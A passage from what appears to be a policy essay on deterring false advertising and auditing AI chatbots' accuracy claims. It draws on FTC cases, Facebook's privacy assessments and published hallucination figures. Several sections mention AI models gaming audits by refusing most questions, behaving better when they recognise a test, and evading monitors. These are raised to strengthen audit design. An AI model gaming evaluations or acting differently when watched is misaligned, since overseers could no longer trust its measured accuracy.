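Here p is the chance that somebody catches the company and makes it pay, F is the penalty, and G is the extra profit from the claim. If a false accuracy figure earns $2 million and regulators catch and penalize one such claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it.

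Taking away a company's gains can't deter it unless detection is certain. The chatbot company that made $300,000 would lose that money if caught and keep it otherwise, so on average it would still profit. Full refunds of $1 million would deter it if the chance of having to pay them were above 30%.

The AA's penalty looks fairly strong by this test. If the hidden fees earned it about £760,000, a total cost of nearly £5 million would deter a similar company whenever the chance of being caught is above about 15%. The gain could have been larger, because a low initial price may attract customers who then buy lessons. It could also have been smaller, because many learners would have paid the fee anyway. The CMA is also trying to raise the chance of catching companies. Osborne Clarke reports that the CMA found the StubHub and Marks Electrical cases with AI agents that go through websites' checkout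 pages as a customer would.

Gains from false advertising are usually much harder to estimate. In *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, Rao and Wang (2015) studied four American products that had to drop their health claims. They used purchase data from a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 households to compare each product's sales before and after its maker settled with the FTC.

| Product | Claim | Fall in monthly revenue | Share of average monthly revenue |
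|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal | Improves children's attentiveness | $3.51 million | 28% |
| Activia yogurt | Helps with slow digestion | $3.82 million | 12% |
| DanActive yogurt drink | Strengthens the body's defences | $0.40 million | 16% |
| Airborne supplement | Protects against colds | $3.63 million | 67% |

The falls are for the first four months after each settlement. Sales of similar products that shoppers were unlikely to buy instead, such as hot oatmeal in the cereal's case, did not drop significantly. The cereal result is especially convincing because the households that stopped buying Frosted Mini-Wheats fastest were those that had first bought it after the claim appeared. The evidence on Activia is weaker because sales of its rival Yoplait fell even more steeply, and Activia didn't lose more customers in the areas that had seen more of its false ads. News coverage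 of the settlements probably contributed too, so the figures reflect both the removal of the claims and the bad publicity.

In January 2008, Kellogg began claiming that Frosted Mini-Wheats improved attentiveness by nearly 20%. The cereal itself had not changed, but its market share rose and did not return to its old level until September 2010. If the claim caused the whole rise, it brought in $105 million of revenue over 32 months. Kellogg later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a class action.

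The $4 million settlement was 3.8% of the $105 million in sales. Even if Kellogg had been certain to pay, the settlement would have deterred the claim only if the company's profit margin on those sales was below 3.8%. (Kellogg also paid $5 million over a separate claim about children's immune systems. A payment of that size would raise the threshold only to 4.8%.) At a 20% margin, Kellogg would have gained $21 million, and with an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have had to exceed $42 million to deter the claim.

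The $105 million is probably too high, since other things may have helped sales. But if the claim caused only a quarter of the rise, the settlement would still have been less than the profit on those sales at any margin above about 15%. The calculation leaves out Kellogg's legal costs and any loss of customers' trust. However, Kellogg benefited from paying years after it made the sales.

Dannon paid more, $21 million to 39 states, over Activia, which had carried its health claim for nearly five years. That sum equals about five and a half months of the revenue Activia lost after the settlement.

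Rao and Wang found that false claims mainly attract new customers and have little effect on loyal ones. AI companies are still competing for millions of first-time subscribers, so they may have more to gain from a false claim than an established cereal brand does.

### Losses on the stock market

Investors can punish a company even when the regulator takes no money. *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* (Higgins and McChesney, 2003) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's study of 23 FTC advertising cases between 1960 and 1975. On average, the companies lost 1–2% of their market value at some point in the month before the FTC's complaint and about another 2% in the month after. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $30 million to $40 million, far more than a typical FTC settlement over AI.

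Mathios, who co-wrote the breakfast cereal research, later studied 136 cases from 1963 to 1985 with Mark Plummer and mostly found even larger losses. Some of the companies that lost value were eventually cleared. A penalty that also falls on innocent companies could discourage truthful advertising, especially if companies are unsure what the FTC will object to.

Only companies that settled on the same day the FTC announced its case lost nothing measurable. Mathios and Plummer suspected that news of the investigation had leaked earlier, so the loss had already happened. Higgins and McChesney's explanation is that many of the claims in these cases had never influenced customers, so the companies lost nothing by giving them up.

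A television campaign for Wonder Bread in 2000 showed a character called Professor Wonder looking into a child's ear and seeing sluggish brain cells, which began to dance when the child ate a slice. The FTC thought the ad implied that the bread's calcium would make children think better. Its maker, Interstate Bakeries, dropped the ads after a couple of months because they weren't working, and settled with the FTC in March 2002. Interstate's share price didn't react. Sales data from 21 cities over three years showed no sign that the brain-cell ads sold more bread than the company's other ads.

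Higgins and McChesney had worked as consultants for Interstate Bakeries on the case, though nobody paid them to write the article. Their explanation fits this campaign well, but the company had already abandoned the campaign as a failure, so it is a poor guide to other campaigns. The FTC's economists also objected that failing to find an effect on sales doesn't prove there wasn't one.

The article's cost-benefit argument is less persuasive. Higgins and McChesney estimate that the ads could have cost shoppers at most about $91,000, and they compare this with a possible loss of $16.3 million to Interstate Bakeries' shareholders. But they took the second figure from earlier studies of other companies, and their own analysis found no loss to Interstate's shareholders.

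Investors are unlikely to penalize AI companies much for deceptive advertising. The FTC announced the "Active Listening" complaints and settlements together, and in the older studies companies lost no share value when it did that. Many small sellers of AI apps have no publicly traded shares. A large developer's share price depends on so much other news that a dispute over one accuracy figure might have no noticeable effect.

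### Why a weaker penalty might help buyers

Rhodes and Wilson (2018) argue in *False advertising* that a legislature can make buyers worse off by setting penalties high enough to stop every false claim, even if the buyers are perfectly rational.

In the model, one company sells a product that is either good or bad, and only the company knows which. It chooses a price and a claim, and a regulator fines it if the claim is false. If the fine is very large, a company with a bad product never lies, so buyers believe every claim. If the fine is very small, it always lies, and buyers ignore the claim. If the fine is in between, it sometimes lies, and buyers only partly believe the claim.

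Lowering the fine then leads more buyers to pay too much for a bad product. It also makes buyers trust the claim less, so a seller with a good product can't charge as much. Suppose a good AI tutor could charge $30 a month if everybody believed its advertising, but only $25 if some ads for AI tutors were false. Its customers would save $5 a month, while people who bought a bad tutor would overpay. Rhodes and Wilson work out when the savings outweigh the harm, which depends on how demand responds to price.

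The benefit of false advertising comes from weakening a monopolist, so it should shrink where rivals already keep prices down. The model also measures harm in money, but a lower subscription price does little to compensate someone who takes a dangerous combination of medicines because an ad persuaded them to trust the chatbot. Many real buyers also won't know how often AI companies exaggerate, so they can't discount the claims correctly. The theory gives regulators a reason not to assume that the best amount of false advertising is zero, but little reason to be lenient about health or safety.

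### Bans and compliance reports

When a company has no money left, restricting its future business may be the only remedy with much effect. The FBA Machine order permanently bans the company and its owner from selling business opportunities. It also prohibits them from misrepresenting any important fact about any product, including whether the product uses AI to raise profits. For 20 years, the owner must give a copy of the order to the managers of any business he controls.

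Much of this supervision depends on what defendants choose to report. A year after the order, each defendant has to send the FTC a sworn account of its businesses and how it is complying. Lying would be perjury, which is a deterrent, but the FTC still has to detect the lie.

A long order can also end early, as Rytr's did a year after it became final.

### How Facebook's assessors missed its failings

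For larger companies, the FTC has often also required outside assessments. The best-known example is Facebook, which in 2012 settled FTC allegations that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed it to be shared. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out the assessments. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the two years to February 2017. In that period, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had collected data on users and their friends and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this had affected up to 87 million people. The public learned the scale of the data collection from journalists in 2018.

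In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the 2012 order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. The FTC could demand a penalty of that size because Facebook was already under an order, and *AMG Capital* did not change the agency's power to seek penalties for order violations.

One of the assessments' three weaknesses was their scope. The assessor checked whether Facebook's listed privacy controls were in place and working, but a control can work as described without protecting anybody. For example, Facebook could show that it had rules against developers selling users' data without showing whether developers obeyed them.

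The assessor also relied heavily on Facebook's own account. Management described the privacy programme and asserted that it was effective, and the assessor gave an opinion on that assertion. If management left a problem out, the assessor had little reason to look for it.

Finally, Facebook hired the firm that assessed it. There is no proof that this changed the result, but an assessor that wants the next contract has a reason to avoid awkward questions. Evolv's supposedly independent report on its weapons scanners raised a similar concern.

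The 2019 order fixed part of this. Assessors must now gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what management tells them. The FTC can also approve or remove assessors, though Facebook still pays them.

AI auditors could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose a developer tells the public that it constantly monitors the agents it is testing. An auditor working in the old way would read the monitoring policy, confirm that the software was installed and interview the staff. A company could pass all of these checks even if nobody looked at the alerts. A better auditor would have an agent attempt something forbidden in a safe environment, without warning the monitoring team, and measure how long the team took to notice.

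An auditor needs the right to choose what to test, and access to systems and records that management hasn't selected. The White House accord calls for external auditors, and whether it achieves much will depend on these details. A regulator could choose each auditor and bill the developer, or pay auditors from an industry levy, like the advertising levy that funds the ASA. The developer would still bear the cost, but it couldn't replace an auditor for finding a problem.

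## How an audit of a deployed AI's claims would work

To judge a chatbot, a regulator has to measure how often its answers are wrong. An audit that does this could take most of its steps from advertising regulation, though no advertising regulator appears to run one yet.

| Step | What the auditor does | Where the practice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose subjects | Picks those where false answers cost users most | The FTC's weighing of what happens if a claim is false |
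| 2. Sample | Draws real conversations and adds test questions | The ASA's monitoring of ads already in circulation |
| 3. Extract claims | Lists what each answer states or implies | The FTC's and NAD's reading of an ad's net impression |
| 4. Judge | Marks each claim as supported, unsupported or false | The CAP Code's demand for documentary evidence |
| 5. Weigh | Separates errors that matter from those that don't | The FTC's materiality test |
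| 6. Hear the company | Sends a draft and considers the reply | The ASA's draft recommendations |
| 7. Publish | Releases the results and the method | The ASA's weekly rulings and Texas's settlement with Pieces |
| 8. Retest | Repeats the audit when the model changes | The FTC's order against Workado |

### Evidence for one answer or for many

The duty to hold evidence before making a claim is hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody knows beforehand what it will tell a user.

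One solution is to collect evidence for each answer as the chatbot writes it. Before telling a user that two medicines are safe together, the chatbot could look the pair up in an official database, and the company could save the entry it finds. This works for subjects where somebody maintains a list of right answers, such as drug interactions, voting deadlines or an airline's refund rules. It works much less well for questions such as which treatment would be best for a 70-year-old with several illnesses.

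*Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on a roundtable discussion, noted that language models rarely gave users sources. Many chatbots now link to sources under their answers, but a link doesn't necessarily meet the FTC's expectation that a company "possess and rely upon" its evidence. A chatbot that writes an answer and then searches for a page that seems to agree has not relied on that page.

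The other solution is to hold evidence about the error rate for a whole class of answers. A rope maker breaks a few of its ropes and assumes that the rest are similar. A developer could likewise test thousands of answers about drug interactions before release and keep the results. It would have evidence before anyone uses the chatbot, even though nobody has checked the particular answer a user gets. The class has to be narrow, because a 1% error rate for all health questions could hide a 20% error rate for questions about rarely used drugs.

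A sensible rule would require evidence for each individual answer when the answer is easy to look up and a mistake could injure someone. For other answers, it would require evidence that answers of that class are generally accurate. American law doesn't clearly require either kind of evidence for an ordinary answer. But a company that advertises its chatbot as "98% accurate on medicines" already needs evidence about its answers on medicines as a class, because the figure is a capability claim.

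### "Truthful AI" and later proposals

If companies have to prove an error rate, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues suggested that AI systems should meet a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains as statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false". Negligence is easier to assess than lying because nobody has to work out what the system believed or intended. Evans and colleagues also proposed institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release, and expected the standards to rise over time.

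The FTC made a similar choice in *Pfizer*, where it considered whether the company had good grounds for its claim, regardless of the company's honesty.

Later writers disagree about how broad the duty should be. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the law should make developers reduce "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers with factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Such answers could degrade public knowledge and make it more uniform over time. According to Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, they found that existing duties to tell the truth often don't apply to private companies, and cover platforms or people but not chatbots. They would require transparency and involve the public to stop a few companies from controlling what counts as true.

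The roundtable's participants generally preferred rules for particular sectors and risks to a broad duty of truthfulness, partly because of the free-speech problem.

The audit is closer to the roundtable's approach, because it starts with subjects where errors are harmful. It also lets a regulator define "unacceptably likely" as a number, such as 1% for drug interactions and 5% for film trivia. But it would miss some of the harm that worries Wachter and colleagues. If every chatbot gave the same accurate but narrow account of a war, each claim would pass, but readers would learn less about the war than they could have.

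### Choosing subjects and conversations

An auditor could rank subjects by how many people ask about them, how often the answers are wrong in a small pilot, and how much harm a typical mistake does. Error rates vary widely by subject. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 60% of conversations about dates and times, 60% of those about maths and numbers, and 41% of conversations overall. Mistakes about dates can be harmful because voting deadlines and medication schedules depend on them.

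Users' reactions can also reveal problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find a chatbot's unknown faults from how people respond to it. This is like a complaints office that reads every conversation, but it misses wrong answers that users believe. Pharmacists and poison centres may be better guides to which mistakes are dangerous.

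The auditor should then draw a random sample of real conversations on each subject, because invented ones can give a different result. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people's conversations with an assistant to those of software imitating users. The conversations with people had significantly more hallucinations, apparently because people asked for specific things the assistant couldn't provide, such as a particular weather forecast. However, the people flagged errors in their own conversations, while outside annotators checked the simulated ones, which may explain some of the difference.

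Test questions are still useful for dangers that a random sample would rarely include, such as a harmful combination of two uncommon drugs. The auditor should report those results separately, since deliberately difficult questions don't represent ordinary use. The auditor should also choose the sampling dates after they have passed, so that the company can't prepare for them.

### Turning answers into claims

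A long answer may be partly right, so the auditor has to divide it up. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method called FActScore, which splits an answer into "atomic facts" and checks how many of them a reliable source supports.

An audit also needs to check the links between facts. *FECT* (2025), which gives instructions for checking AI summaries of customer calls, uses the example of a statement that a customer was annoyed about slow delivery. That statement contains four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. A chatbot might tell a user that two medicines are safe together because both are sold without a prescription. Even if both claims are true, the reasoning is wrong, and the user may apply it to another pair that isn't safe.

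Dividing an answer into separate claims can also hide what is wrong with it. Four true sentences about a drug can mislead if the chatbot leaves out an important warning. The FTC would judge the net impression, so the auditor should also list what a reasonable user would conclude from the whole answer.

Reviewers then mark each claim as supported, false, or unsupported, meaning there is no adequate evidence either way. How the third category is counted can make a large difference to the error rate. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sorted 85,022 claims and found 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The error rate is 6.5% if only hallucinated claims count and 9.1% if unverifiable ones count too. In the ASA's study of alcohol ads, the ASA and CAP also kept a separate category for the 1% that were ambiguous and needed further investigation.

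The auditor has to count refusals as well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on a test of factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini gave a slightly larger share of right answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often. But a company could exploit an audit that reported only errors, because a chatbot that refused nearly every question about medicines would have a very low error rate.

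### A worked example

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot is "98% accurate on medicines". An auditor samples 3,000 conversations about medicines, each containing four factual claims, or 12,000 claims. Reviewers find that 360 of them (3%) lack support. Of these, 240 are false and 120 have no adequate evidence either way.

The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.31 percentage points, but it assumes that the claims are independent. Claims in the same conversation often aren't, since a chatbot that confuses two drugs with similar names may make several related mistakes. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by

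1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means that one error tells you nothing about the next claim, and 1 means that all the claims in a conversation are right or wrong together. With four claims and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 1.3. The margin grows by the square root of that, to about 0.35 points, so the real rate is probably between 2.65% and 3.35%.

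A company must have evidence for its advertising, and here the evidence supports only 97% of the AI's claims. It would therefore not be enough for the company to reply that only 240 claims were false, even though that matches the advertised 2%.

At five minutes per claim, checking 12,000 claims would take 1,000 hours. The auditor could instead use software that catches 90% of bad claims and clears 95% of good ones. If 360 of the claims were bad, the software would flag 324 of them, but also 582 of the 11,640 good ones. Only 36% of its 906 flags would be right, and an auditor who published them all as errors would report an error rate more than twice the true one.

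So people have to review the flags, as the ASA's experts do with ads. They should also check some of the claims that the software cleared, which still include 36 bad ones. If they checked 1,000 of those cleared claims at random, they would expect to find about three bad ones, and could estimate the total from that. The whole job would take about 160 hours, but the margin of error would be wider, at about half a point, because the estimate of missed claims depends on so few examples.

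### Which errors matter

An error about the year a drug went on sale matters much less than an error about a safe dose. The FTC's presumption that health claims are material doesn't help much in distinguishing serious errors from minor ones, since nearly every claim in this sample is about health. Reviewers would have to consider how each error might change what a user does.

Suppose they decide that 270 of the 360 unsupported claims would make little difference, 78 could cost someone time or money, and 12 could injure someone. Those 12 are 0.1% of all the claims, but if the chatbot has a million such conversations a month, it would make about 4,000 dangerous statements in that time at the same rate. Because this estimate is based on only 12 cases, the real number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 7,000, which is a good reason to take a larger sample of the riskiest questions.

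The auditor could combine the three groups into one score, but would have to decide how many wasted afternoons equal one injury. Existing law gives little help. In *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), Gillis, Stacy and colleagues turned the American ban on unfair practices into measurable tests for lending software, and found that regulators had not clarified what counts as "substantial injury" from an algorithm's decision. Publishing the three counts separately avoids the problem and lets readers use their own judgement.

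### Error rates published in 2025 and 2026

Some developers already publish figures of this kind, and OpenAI's show how much depends on the method. A chart from August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the share of wrong claims as 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. According to Aigazine, a later OpenAI report put the rate at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also gave new figures for the August model:

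| GPT-5 Thinking | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 chart | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Later report | 1.1% | 7.3% |

One measure fell by three-quarters while the other rose by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to have caused that, so OpenAI probably changed the questions, the grading or the way it counted claims. The fair comparison is between 1.1% and 0.8%, so a customer who compared 4.5% in the first report with 0.8% in the second would greatly overestimate the improvement.

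Whether an audit counts errors per claim or per conversation matters as much as its method. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* found at least one hallucination in 163 of 400 conversations (41%), which sounds far worse than OpenAI's figures. But if just 3% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 11% of conversations with four claims would contain an error, as would 40% of those with 17 claims.

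Long conversations can also dominate an average. Suppose nine conversations have two claims each, all correct, and a tenth has 42 claims, 12 of them wrong. Then 20% of all claims are wrong, but the average error rate per conversation is about 3%. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support chatbots, averages by conversation so that each one counts equally. An auditor could publish both figures, the first to describe the chatbot's overall output and the second to describe a typical conversation.

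Percentage improvements are even less informative, because they omit the actual error rates. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports OpenAI's 2026 announcement that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. That could mean the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

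Companies can easily change a published figure, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the model's stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the technical report didn't give the number of test items. With 400 items, the margin of error on 4.2% would be about 2 points, so chance could explain much of the difference, but it almost certainly couldn't if there were 12,000.

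### The company's reply, publication and retesting

Before publishing, the auditor should send the company the disputed claims and the reasons for each decision. The company would need more than the ASA's five working days to answer 360 findings. It could produce better evidence or argue that a reviewer misread an answer. If it successfully challenged 60 findings, the rate would fall from 3% to 2.5%.

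This procedure favours the company, because the company will never object when a reviewer wrongly marks a false claim as supported. A second reviewer should therefore re-examine a random sample of the claims marked as supported as well.

The published report should give the model version, the dates, the number of conversations and claims, the refusal rate, the margin of error and the rules for judging claims. A hospital or a rival company could then check whether the figure means what the advertising suggests.

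When the company changes its model, the auditor could replay the same 3,000 conversations, replacing the old answers with the new model's. OpenAI already does something similar before release, though so far it has mostly looked for misbehaviour and prohibited content. Its technical report *GPT-5.5* describes replaying recent conversations with the new model after removing identifying details. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to test forecasts of how often its models would misbehave. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by far more.

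If forecasts of factual errors were about as good, a predicted error rate of 3% could turn out to be 2% or 4.5%. That is accurate enough to warn a company before launch, but not to support a claim of 98% accuracy, so the auditor would need a fresh sample after release. Two full audits of 12,000 claims could reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 4%, but not from 3% to 3.3%.

### Disputed facts

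*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* objects that it is often hard to decide whether a statement is true, because the statement may be vague or subjective, or experts may disagree. The audit can deal with much of this by judging how the chatbot presented the claim. If specialists disagree about a drug's safety in pregnancy, the audit would mark "it is safe" as unsupported and "specialists disagree" as supported. Similarly, advertising law lets a pomegranate juice company with inconclusive evidence say that the evidence is inconclusive.

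When a chatbot gives a vague answer, an evaluator could cross-examine it, for example by asking whether the user would change their mind after researching the subject for a day. The replies could clarify what the chatbot meant, but they would also need checking, since they are claims from the same system.

Reviewers can also be wrong. An audit measures whether a chatbot's answers match the sources its reviewers trust, and a company that wants a good score will train its chatbot to match them. If the official guidance is out of date, reviewers could penalise a better answer. The main protection is the company's right to reply, which works only if reviewers are willing to accept new research over their usual source.

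A reader commenting on *Truthful AI* suggested letting people choose among competing evaluation bodies. That might work for contested history or politics, where a single official judge would be alarming, but another comment raised the concern that it would divide people into separate information worlds. It would be a bad idea for drug interactions, because a company could choose the most lenient body. The simplest course is to leave contested political questions out of the audit and focus on subjects where qualified people mostly agree.

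### Private conversations

The best evidence is in conversations that users expect to be private. In its own study, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details, published only totals, and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. These are reasonable protections, but people who refuse permission may ask more sensitive questions, so leaving them out could distort a sample of conversations about medicines. Someone who mentions a rare illness and a small town may also still be identifiable after their name is removed.

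Auditors could use public conversations instead of private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates in OpenAI's private data. The public data predicted the real rates to within a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old.

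But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with AI agents than for the other categories. The six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the categories closest to false output claims, so public conversations are a poor substitute in the area this audit would cover.

Auditors probably need access to the company's own records. They could work inside its systems, read conversations only after identifying details are removed, and take away just the counts and a few reworded examples.

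### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. It recognised traditional tests almost every time, but many of those were artificial programming tasks. A plainly worded question about two medicines might be harder to recognise as a test.

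Saved conversations are the best protection against a chatbot recognising that it is being tested, because it gave those answers before anyone had chosen the conversations for an audit. When auditors write test questions, they can copy the way real users write and send the questions through ordinary customer accounts. If the chatbot makes far fewer mistakes on the test questions than on similar real ones, it may be recognising the test.

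The company could also tamper with its records. The auditor can use their own accounts to help detect this, by checking the company's records against what the chatbot told them.

### Auditors paid by the company

An audit can fail because the auditor wants to please the company paying for it, which may have happened with Facebook's privacy assessors. Software can have a similar bias. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, and warned that it might favour OpenAI's. A second judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. More reassuringly, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool developed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, for the 11 models that both covered.

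An auditor should therefore use checking software from at least two companies, and have people settle the disagreements.

Regulators can test the human auditors too. Before an audit, a regulator could slip 100 claims it knows are false into the list of 12,000. If the auditor marked 40 of them as supported, nobody should trust the other results. The regulator could also choose a second firm to recheck 600 of the real claims without seeing the first firm's decisions.

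These checks would catch a lenient auditor, but not one who agreed to examine only the subjects the chatbot handles well. The regulator should choose the subjects itself.
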